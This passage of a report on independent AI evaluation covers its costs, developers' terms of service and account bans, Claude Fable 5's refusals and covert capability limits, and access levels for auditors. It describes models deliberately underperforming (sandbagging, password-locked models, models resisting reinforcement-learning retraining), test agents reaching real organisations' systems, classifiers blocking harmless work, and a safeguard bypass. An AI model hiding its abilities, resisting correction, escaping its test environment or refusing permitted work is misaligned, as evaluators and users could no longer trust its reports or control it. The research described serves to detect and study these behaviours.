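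The cleanup took much longer than the test. AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its riskiest evaluations while several of its teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it could resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October, two months after the incident. A university group would have had to do the same work without several teams, or stop its evaluations.

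A simple configuration error in a test environment can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, all built by the same outside partner, were connected to it by mistake. Anthropic found three of the four cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and later searched 481 million.

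The work needed to isolate an agent depends on the test. For programming or mathematics tasks, a team can usually download the necessary software beforehand and run the agent with no network connection, which takes almost no extra work beyond checking that the connection is off. Tests on live websites need a list of permitted sites and someone to watch for trouble. A test of how well an agent attacks networks while it has internet access needs security engineers and live monitoring, and a team without them shouldn't run it. Free guidance is available for the simpler cases, including AISI's sandboxing toolkit and *Securing AI testing environments*, from the Australian government's cyber security website.

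### Whether AI can do this work

Coding agents can now write much of the software that an evaluation needs, which should help small teams more than large ones. Designing a good evaluation is harder. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on this task in October. Each model had three hours, with $100 to cover the cost of running it and another $100 for trying out draft questions. It had to produce at least 100 questions on coding, office work and reasoning, along with code to grade them. The questions had to give roughly the same results as 14 established benchmarks.

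Zhang and colleagues then ran each finished evaluation on 13 models, nine of which the AI designers had not been able to try, with a limit of $120 for the whole set. The best evaluation, by Grok 4.7, put about 75% of pairs of models in the same order as the established benchmarks did. Guessing would get 50%, and the ceiling is 91% because the benchmarks sometimes disagree with one another. One evaluation reached the spending limit before every model had been tested.

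A much simpler method did nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues drew 120 questions at random from public tests, with a fixed number from each source, and got 68% of pairs right. Only four of the eight completed AI designs ordered the same models better than this sample did. Each AI designer made just one attempt, so the experiment is weak evidence about which model is the best designer.

The designers found and fixed faults, including invalid examples, wrong answers and questions that didn't match their marking schemes, but they left others in. Several evaluations cut models off before they had finished answering, and Grok's evaluation gave nearly all the weight for office work to six of its 20 questions.

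A rough ranking of 13 models is good value for a team with $320. But people had already chosen what to measure and built the 14 benchmarks, and the AI designers only had to imitate the results. A team testing something nobody has measured has no such results to imitate and has to argue that its tasks are the right ones.

Agents have done worse at research that goes beyond imitation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

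AI is also useful for reading transcripts, which no small team could do by hand at the scale of HAL, but it can't yet replace human reviewers. METR still has several people check the runs that its software flags, and Anthropic's first search, which an AI agent carried out, missed an incident. So AI probably saves a lot of time on writing code but much less on deciding whether a result is believable.

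### How many people it takes

The estimates below assume 40-hour weeks, 45 working weeks a year and three paid human attempts per new task. They leave out any savings from coding agents. The hours per task are guesses, and real tasks vary enormously.

| Programme | Assumed work | Staff time | Paid human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: run an existing 100-task benchmark on six models | 1 week of setup; 2 days per model on access and scaffold; 1 week of runs and restarts; 1 week reviewing 120 flagged runs at 20 minutes each; 3 weeks of analysis and writing | about 8 weeks | none |
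| Medium: build a 100-task benchmark and do the same with it | 20 hours per task to write, check and repair; 20 weeks of other engineering; 8 weeks of testing | about 78 weeks, or three people for about seven months | 600 hours, at 2 hours each |
| Continuous: test 12 new models a year and keep the tasks hard enough | 3 people for 2 weeks per model; 75 new tasks at 40 hours each; 2 full-time engineers for infrastructure and isolation; 1 research lead | about 282 weeks a year, or six people | 1,800 hours a year, at 8 hours each |

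If a full-time employee costs $150,000 a year, the small programme needs about $28,000 of staff time, plus $8,700 of model usage at the prices in the earlier worked example. The medium programme needs about $260,000 of staff time and $72,000 of human attempts at $120 an hour. The continuous programme needs nearly $1.2 million a year for staff and human attempts combined.

A doctoral student can do the small programme in a term, and universities often don't count that time as a cost, which is partly why evaluation looks cheap to them. A good research grant can cover the medium programme. The continuous one needs permanent engineers, and few university departments can hire them or keep them once a company makes an offer. The medium estimate is the most sensitive to the guess about how long tasks take to write. If each task takes 40 hours instead of 20, the estimate grows from 78 weeks to 128.

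## Terms of service, account bans and changing models

A team with the money, tasks and engineers to study a closed model still needs the developer's permission. Every request goes through an account, and the developer can refuse the request, close the account or replace the model. Account holders agree to a contract, called the terms of service, and to a usage policy that lists what they may not do. If a customer breaks the policy, the developer can close the account or sue.

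### What developers forbid

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, looked for equivalents in the other four companies' terms, and added to the list any clauses that Anthropic didn't have.

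All five developers prohibited illegal uses, incitement to violence, harm to children and abuse of the platform. Platform abuse often includes jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. A study of how easily people can jailbreak a model can therefore break the rules even if its purpose is to get the weakness fixed.

Other clauses affect research unrelated to attacks. OpenAI didn't allow national security or intelligence uses without its review and approval, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to request that review. Anthropic banned systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers and police forces have begun trying AI in interviews, and a researcher who tests how well a model judges interviewees may be breaking the developer's terms.

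Developers also restrict research methods. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users prohibited extracting output automatically, reverse engineering its models and using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's consumer terms allowed bots and scripts only through its API, and Google's terms for the Gemini API also prohibited building competitors.

An ordinary benchmark run through an API should not break any of these rules. A script that types thousands of questions into a chatbot's website probably breaks at least one, and trying to recover a model's hidden instructions might count as reverse engineering. It is less clear whether a team may train a small grader on a large model's answers, because that depends on whether the grader counts as competing with the large model.

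It can also be hard to tell which rules apply. Google had separate terms for the Gemini API and for its APIs in general, plus a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. AI developers can change such documents during a funded project.

### What developers enforce

A developer's terms of service are a poor guide to what it will enforce. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues pointed out that people were using xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of children. This broke xAI's terms, and the company had said it would suspend offenders, but the researchers found that little had been done to stop the practice.

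*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of enforcement against researchers. Its 23 authors, many of whom test AI systems themselves, knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. The paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax" and says Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most.

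They described only one case in detail, that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author who had shown that Midjourney's system could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users from opening new accounts.

Nobody knows how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues kept most cases confidential to protect the researchers, and they gave no count of suspensions or of researchers who had no trouble. They also acknowledged that their sample left out people who had chosen not to do safety research, had no access to the models or were put off by uncertainty about their legal liability. Davidson and colleagues studied documents and didn't interview affected researchers.

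Research continues despite the rules. Longpre and colleagues listed many published jailbreaks of commercial models, and the HAL team completed more than 21,000 agent runs. Bans therefore probably stop few ordinary benchmark studies. They may do more damage to research on jailbreaks, copyright and harmful content, but published papers can't show how many such studies researchers abandoned. Losing an account also does more harm than a single failed project, because the researcher may need the account for all their other work.

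### Testing the product people use

Studies of consumer products face a more immediate obstacle. In *Testing the Black Box* (2026), Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues set out to test whether chatbots give different health advice to different people, and whether they tell users what they want to hear. They created simulated users who varied in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about attitudes to subjects such as vaccination into multi-turn conversations.

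Plain factual questions tended to get stable answers, which could hide a problem that appears only after a user pushes back several times. The team couldn't tell which signals affected the answers. A chatbot might use the person's location, cookies, earlier conversations, saved memories or type of subscription, and the researchers couldn't always reset a session to a clean state. If two accounts got different advice, the difference might be due to personalisation or chance.

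Repeating each conversation many times would help separate the two, but rate limits, bot detection and the terms of service restricted large-scale testing through the website. The API is easier to automate, but it may lack the consumer product's memory, personalisation and safety filters, so a clean result is weak evidence about what a patient sees in the app.

Gorijavolu and colleagues concluded that no reliable framework exists for independent tests of health chatbots in ordinary use. They reported obstacles but gave no figures for how often the advice varied, so their study doesn't show how common the problem is. Outsiders can still study flattery to some extent. Independent work in *Science*, which they cite, found that leading models approved of users' actions more often than human reviewers did, including when those actions involved deception or harm. Personalisation is much harder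 to test, because the researcher has to control signals that the developer doesn't disclose.

A team could ask volunteers to hold the conversations on their own accounts, which would avoid automation and give realistic conditions. But this would be slow, and the volunteers' account histories would differ in ways the researchers couldn't fully measure.

### Models that change or disappear

A researcher needs the same model to repeat an experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them too much. Anyone who had measured flattery in that version could no longer check the result on the live product. Gorijavolu and colleagues warn that a developer can also change a chatbot's instructions, filters or memory without giving it a new version number, so outsiders may not know that anything has changed.

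Developers also retire models. In March 2023, a few months after the HELM paper appeared, OpenAI shut down public access to its Codex programming models with a few days' notice. One of them, code-cushman-001, had been the cheapest model for HELM to test. The HELM team had published every response, so others can still check the scoring, but they can't test the model on new questions.

Evaluators lack some information even while a model is available. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. An evaluator who sees only a summary is less likely to learn whether a model failed because it misunderstood the task or because it recognized that it was being tested. Longpre and colleagues noted that researchers also often need token probabilities and a version that stays fixed, which closed models rarely offer.

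### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Several of these problems affected one model within a month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking or biology, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

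Evaluators then had to choose how to score the substituted answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis counted them, which gave a blended score for two models. Vals AI published one set of scores with the substitutes and another that treated every refusal as a failure. It found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the refusal rate was about 35%, and the system sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task.

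The choice of rule can change the result greatly. Suppose Fable 5 refuses 35 of 100 tasks and solves 46 of the other 65, and Opus 4.8 takes over the 35 refused tasks and solves 18.

| Scoring rule | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count the substitute's answers | 64% | How useful the whole service is to a customer |
| Treat refusals as failures | 46% | How often Fable 5 itself completes a task |
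| Leave out refused tasks | 71% | How well Fable 5 does on the tasks it is allowed to attempt |

None of these scores measures how good the underlying model is at hacking or biology, which many safety evaluators want to know. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that its successor, Mythos 5.1, was likewise open only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. A university therefore could not measure these abilities by paying for more Fable 5 runs.

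In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), Goldman reports that Anthropic had also, without telling users, made the model give deliberately weakened answers to requests related to developing cutting-edge AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, the safety document it published with the model. According to the passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company could weaken answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training.

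Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But the affected requests might make up most of a benchmark of AI research ability. The safeguard could have made an agent fail many tasks, and evaluators would have mistaken this for a lack of ability. Rerunning the tasks or raising the token budget wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

After protests from researchers, Anthropic apologised within a day of the release and said it would make the limit visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal, according to a company notice reproduced on Simon Willison's blog. Evaluators could then at least tell refusals from failures.

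On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, as Reuters reported in *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 16, Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 first on its index with a score of 60, four points ahead of second-placed Opus 4.8, and listed it as unavailable. Nobody outside Anthropic could therefore check the leading score, which included some answers from Opus 4.8.

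METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a new model, so even a specialist team that started on the day of release would have lost access before finishing. Even if Anthropic could have checked nationality, the order would have shut out researchers abroad and foreign students at American universities.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's fuller explanation is that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, found that they could do the same things, and regarded Amazon's finding as minor.

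The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to search for and fix security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A team that repeated a June coding test in July might therefore have received more answers from Opus 4.8 and a different score, even though it had requested the same model.

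A team can limit the damage by saving every output and recording the date, the version identifier and which model answered each request. It also needs to record the date of any developer document it relies on, because these can change too. Two days after the release, Anthropic corrected the effort setting it had given for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a published benchmark, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). Anyone who had used the first version to try to reproduce the result would have used the wrong setting.

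### Safe harbours and the case for restrictions

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies keep their rules but offer a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who do research in good faith. They adapted the idea from earlier proposals for social media and computer security. They assessed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some already protected people who reported traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. These protections generally didn't cover jailbreaks or tests for hateful output, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

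The proposal has two parts because a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. This would cover, for example, claims under American laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing technical protections. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. A company can't protect researchers from criminal charges; that would require government action.

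The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could provide an independent appeal after a suspension. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has since written a standard promise that companies can adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. The statement does not explicitly promise to keep accounts open or set up an appeals process.

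The statement also covers only work meant mainly to improve the safety or security of a system or its users, and the researcher has to report the work to the company. Someone who finds a jailbreak would easily qualify, but a team that ranks ten models on office work may not. Each company can authorise tests only on its own systems, so a study of six developers' models would need a promise from each. Davidson and colleagues want developers to add a standard research clause to their terms instead, and Gorijavolu and colleagues were still asking for safe harbours in June 2026.

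Developers have reason to be cautious. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who misused the results would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, since a promise not to sue honest researchers gives attackers nothing. It works less well for access to dangerous abilities, because a later review can't take back instructions someone already has. But a developer can keep a researcher's account open without switching off its filters, so the risk of misuse does little to justify suspending accounts without an appeal.

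A rival could also copy a model by training its own system on the model's answers. HackerOne's statement suggests that duplicating a system to create a competing product may fall outside good-faith research, which seems a reasonable exclusion and does not hinder most evaluators. Anthropic's hidden limit went further, because it weakened help with AI development whether or not the user was copying Claude. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while holding others back.

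Privacy matters to both researchers and AI companies. A safe harbour can require researchers to leave other people's data alone, as Longpre and colleagues propose. But Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. That is a problem for evaluators who must keep their test questions secret, and for anyone testing with confidential medical records. In September, Axios reported that Anthropic was introducing safeguards for businesses that the company said could protect them as well as keeping no data would.

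A safe harbour wouldn't stop a developer from retiring a model or changing its filters, so researchers would need separate commitments to give notice and keep versions stable. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. Even the strongest promise from Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 available after June 12, because the order came from the government.

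## What can be learned only with fine-tuning or access to weights

Even a well-funded team with a secure account and a stable model sees only the model's outputs, which is called black-box access. White-box access lets a team read and change the weights and observe everything the model computes. Grey-box access covers the partial arrangements in between. Outputs are usually enough to compare two products, but they are much weaker evidence that a model can't do something, and there are some questions a team can't answer from outputs at all.

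### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to a model with information about it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) used these levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their access–risk matrix, which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, rates how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model. The table gives RUSI's levels and the risks it rated high.

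| Access | A question it helps to answer | RUSI level | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Can the model do this task with these prompts and tools? | AL1 | Bypassing safeguards |
| Token probabilities | How close was the model to giving a different answer? | AL2 | Bypassing safeguards |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Does a little training bring out an ability that prompts missed? | AL2 | Tampering with the model, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the agreement |
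| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) | Does the model hold information that its answers don't show? | AL2 for a selection, AL3 for all | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Full weights | What could someone who had the model make it do? | AL3 | Everything listed for fine-tuning and for activations |
| Training data and records | Had the model seen the test questions? Where did a fault come from? | AL2 for summaries, AL3 for the data itself | Reconstruction of the developer's methods, accidental exposure |

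The ratings are expert judgements about closed models, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access developers give.

Token probabilities give researchers slightly more access than outputs alone, but they can save a small team money because Miller's method for removing run-to-run noise from multiple-choice tests depends on them.

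The access labels are less consistent than they appear in the table. RUSI puts fine-tuning at AL2, the grey-box level, while Charnock and colleagues list it under white-box access. An evaluation report should therefore list the tools the team had, because "grey-box access" alone doesn't make clear whether the team could fine-tune the model.

### Why a prompt can miss an ability

The simplest reason a model may not show its full ability is that it refuses to answer, as Claude Fable 5 does on biology and cybersecurity. A model may also answer without doing its best. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. A developer could also train a model to do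 badly when auditors test it, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

Alternatively, the model may have learned the material but not the way of working that the test requires. For example, it may get the command format wrong or stop before checking its answer. A few practice examples can fix this, and sometimes a better scaffold or a larger token budget is enough.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it does a task well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if at least one reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to act as a professional French translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. An ability the model possesses is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

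### Showing an ability and excluding one

The definition makes the two possible conclusions very unequal:

A model has an ability if at least one reasonable prompt brings it out, and lacks it if none does.

One success through an ordinary API proves that an agent can do a task, as long as it didn't cheat or remember the answer, but no number of failures proves that it can't, because a different prompt might work.

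A confidence interval applies only to the prompt, scaffold and budget the team used. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model performs with a prompt nobody tried.

Access to the weights allows a more thorough search for a capability, but failing to find it doesn't prove the model lacks it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests before release couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These developers had the weights and every tool in the table, so a team with less access has even weaker evidence when its tests find nothing.

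### Hiding a known ability

When a team finds no sign of an ability in a model, it normally can't tell whether its method failed or the model lacks the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew their models had.

"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" describes an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that was good at programming. The researchers trained it to give good solutions when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. Anyone testing the model without the password would think it was weak. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password, and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

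They repeated this for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, explanations of bugs in code, and a toy task with simple functions. When answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little to learn from.

Training on one area of mathematics also recovered the model's hidden abilities in the others, and training on some tasks recovered abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. These results are encouraging for an evaluator who can write good examples for only part of a test.

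Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, did better than it but often remained well below their real ability, no matter how many examples they were given. This could become a serious problem once models know more than the people who write the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude when testing it for dangerous abilities, which makes a low score on those tests less reassuring.

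They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It worked badly in mathematics because the model, which was imitating Pythia-1B, produced almost no good solutions to learn from.

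Two caveats apply to these successes. First, fine-tuning may more easily undo a lock created by fine-tuning than bring out an ability hidden in some other way. In the toy task, models that had learned the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Second, Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically try to make their models resist clever prompts, so their experiment shows that fine-tuning recovers what an ordinary prompt misses, but not that it beats the best prompt.

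*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers, all on password-locked models. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

### Looking for hidden abilities without knowing the answer

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a more realistic test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which underperformed on purpose.

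Two of the five models performed below their ability. One, which the researchers called Cedar, imitated a weaker model on a wide range of tasks unless its prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the description of its tools. The remaining three were decoys that performed as well as they could. One overused double negatives, another switched languages while reasoning, and the third was a small model padded to look large.

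The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three decoys and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

Much of the investigators' error came from prompting. They had expected a sandbagging model to improve sharply with the right prompt, but Cedar improved less than some honest models did. Even irrelevant prompts, including Bible verses, sometimes raised an honest model's score.

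In a second round of 80 person-hours, the investigators could also fine-tune the models. They exposed Cedar by training it on one correct answer to a question from the relevant test, and they ended with two of five right. They ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by 35 percentage points.

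Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning would have greatly exaggerated how much ability Oak was hiding. Training can add ability as well as reveal it. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no hidden ability, gained 10 points on one set of reasoning problems after training on a single worked answer. Several models became nearly unbeatable at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves in the training example.

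Fine-tuning is therefore better at showing how well a model can perform than at explaining why it performed badly before. That is often enough, because a team worried about hacking mainly needs to know how high the model can score. The team also has to train on the right task. Examples from other tests helped to expose Cedar but not Oak, and general training against refusals helped with neither.

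The game had one team of investigators and two sandbagging models, both built from the same Llama model, so "two of five" is not a general detection rate. But 240 person-hours is six weeks of work for one person, which a university group could easily do. The investigators' main advantage over such a group was permission to train the models.

Reinforcement learning has turned out to be less dependable than it looked in 2024. Jang and colleagues trained reasoning models to underperform deliberately on biosecurity and AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the ability. The models resisted. A common form of this training has a model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts:

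> Learning signal for an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the spread of rewards in the group

If every attempt fails in the same way, every reward equals the average and reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from. A model that avoids good solutions can therefore prevent this kind of retraining. Fine-tuning on worked examples quickly restored the ability, since the examples don't depend on what the model tries. Jang and colleagues built this behaviour into their models, so the result shows a weakness in the method but isn't evidence that released models resist training.

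### Is black-box access insufficient?

The best-known argument for deeper access, made by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, came before most of this evidence. They argue that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so without further assumptions, no finite set of queries can guarantee how the system will behave. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. And an outsider who sees a harmless answer can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

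With the weights, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. This can help auditors choose tests that the developer hasn't already run.

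*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what auditors can learn from outputs. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Queries show how a system actually behaves, the same method works on any model, and black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access.

Access to a model's weights is most clearly needed when the people who might misuse the model will have them too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and prompting the original version can't show what it could do after retraining. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI had not yet released, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model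 o3, which was itself below the level the company classed as high risk. The result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, the same experiment would be less informative about customer misuse. It would still matter if someone might steal the weights or if the model might be sandbagging.

Outsiders can get some of the benefit of white-box attacks without the target's weights by developing attacks on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. An attack that succeeds proves a weakness as well as any other would, but a failed one is ambiguous because the closed model may still be vulnerable to attacks developed on its own weights.

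The benefits of looking inside a model are harder to support. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If nobody could tell from its activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against such flattery than a set of even-handed answers. But the activations might contain this information in a form the auditors' method can't read, so the auditors would again face the difficulty of proving an absence.

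The sandbagging game also showed that such evidence can be hard to use. The investigators had trained simple detectors, called probes, to recognise dishonesty in the activations. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on the warning.

Casper and colleagues are right that audits meant to assure the public that a model lacks a dangerous ability need more than API access. Their title is too broad if read as covering evaluation in general. Through an API, a team can show that one agent fixes more bugs than another, that a chatbot gives worse advice in Swahili, or that a model can complete a certain attack. Access to the weights wouldn't help if runs failed because the agent ran out of tokens or its browser crashed. To decide whether a model had memorised a test, a team needs the training data more than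 the weights.

### What money can't buy

Some of the most useful access doesn't involve weights. A "helpful-only" model is a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. An evaluator could test one through an ordinary API, and Charnock and colleagues say this gives a better idea of the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. It would also avoid most of the scoring problems that refusals caused with Fable 5. But customers normally can't buy such a version at any price.

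Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, are similarly unavailable. Casper and colleagues note that auditors can better judge an attempted fix if they have the model from before and after it. With only the finished model, it is hard to tell whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it.

Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audits to cover this internal use, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. They found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. A benchmark of every model on sale may therefore leave out the most capable model in existence, and nobody outside the company that built it would know how much more capable it was.

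Even invited evaluators get little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues, which would be too short for METR's standard measurement of a new model. Evaluators also have to trust the company about much that they can't check. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two are not yet feasible.

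### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Partial access can also expose secrets, as when researchers used token probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several developers might pass know-how between them. Supervising visitors also takes staff time.

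Evaluators may not need their own copy of a model's weights to do white-box research. Every white-box technique that Casper and colleagues list, except copying the weights, can run remotely on the developer's computers. Evaluators would submit their analysis and receive the results. A related proposal would give them a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, which the developer would then run on the real model and data.

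An evaluator who can't copy the weights lacks the most direct way to steal them, and one who fine-tunes a separate copy doesn't change the model that customers use. RUSI's ratings are too coarse to show how much these restrictions would help, because its matrix groups reading a few activations with reading all the weights, and fine-tuning with rewriting the model's safety controls. The report does recommend environments that block exports, isolated fine-tuning, session logs and passwords that expire automatically.

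Remote access still has unsolved problems. Charnock and colleagues say that tools for keeping a model secret during outside tests probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale. Someone can also sometimes reconstruct weights from results that look harmless, so a developer would have to review some requests, and evaluators would need a way to appeal if the developer refused too many.

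Evaluators could do the most sensitive work in a secure room at the developer's site. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements would cover what the evaluators learn. Developers already accept a similar risk of leaks from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

These measures would make deeper access safer, but they favour organisations that already have money and staff. RUSI recommends screening an evaluator's personnel, requiring secure storage for transcripts and assessing the evaluator's security before it gets access. Meeting those conditions could easily take a small university group more work than fine-tuning a model on one example.

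## Open-weight models as substitutes for closed ones

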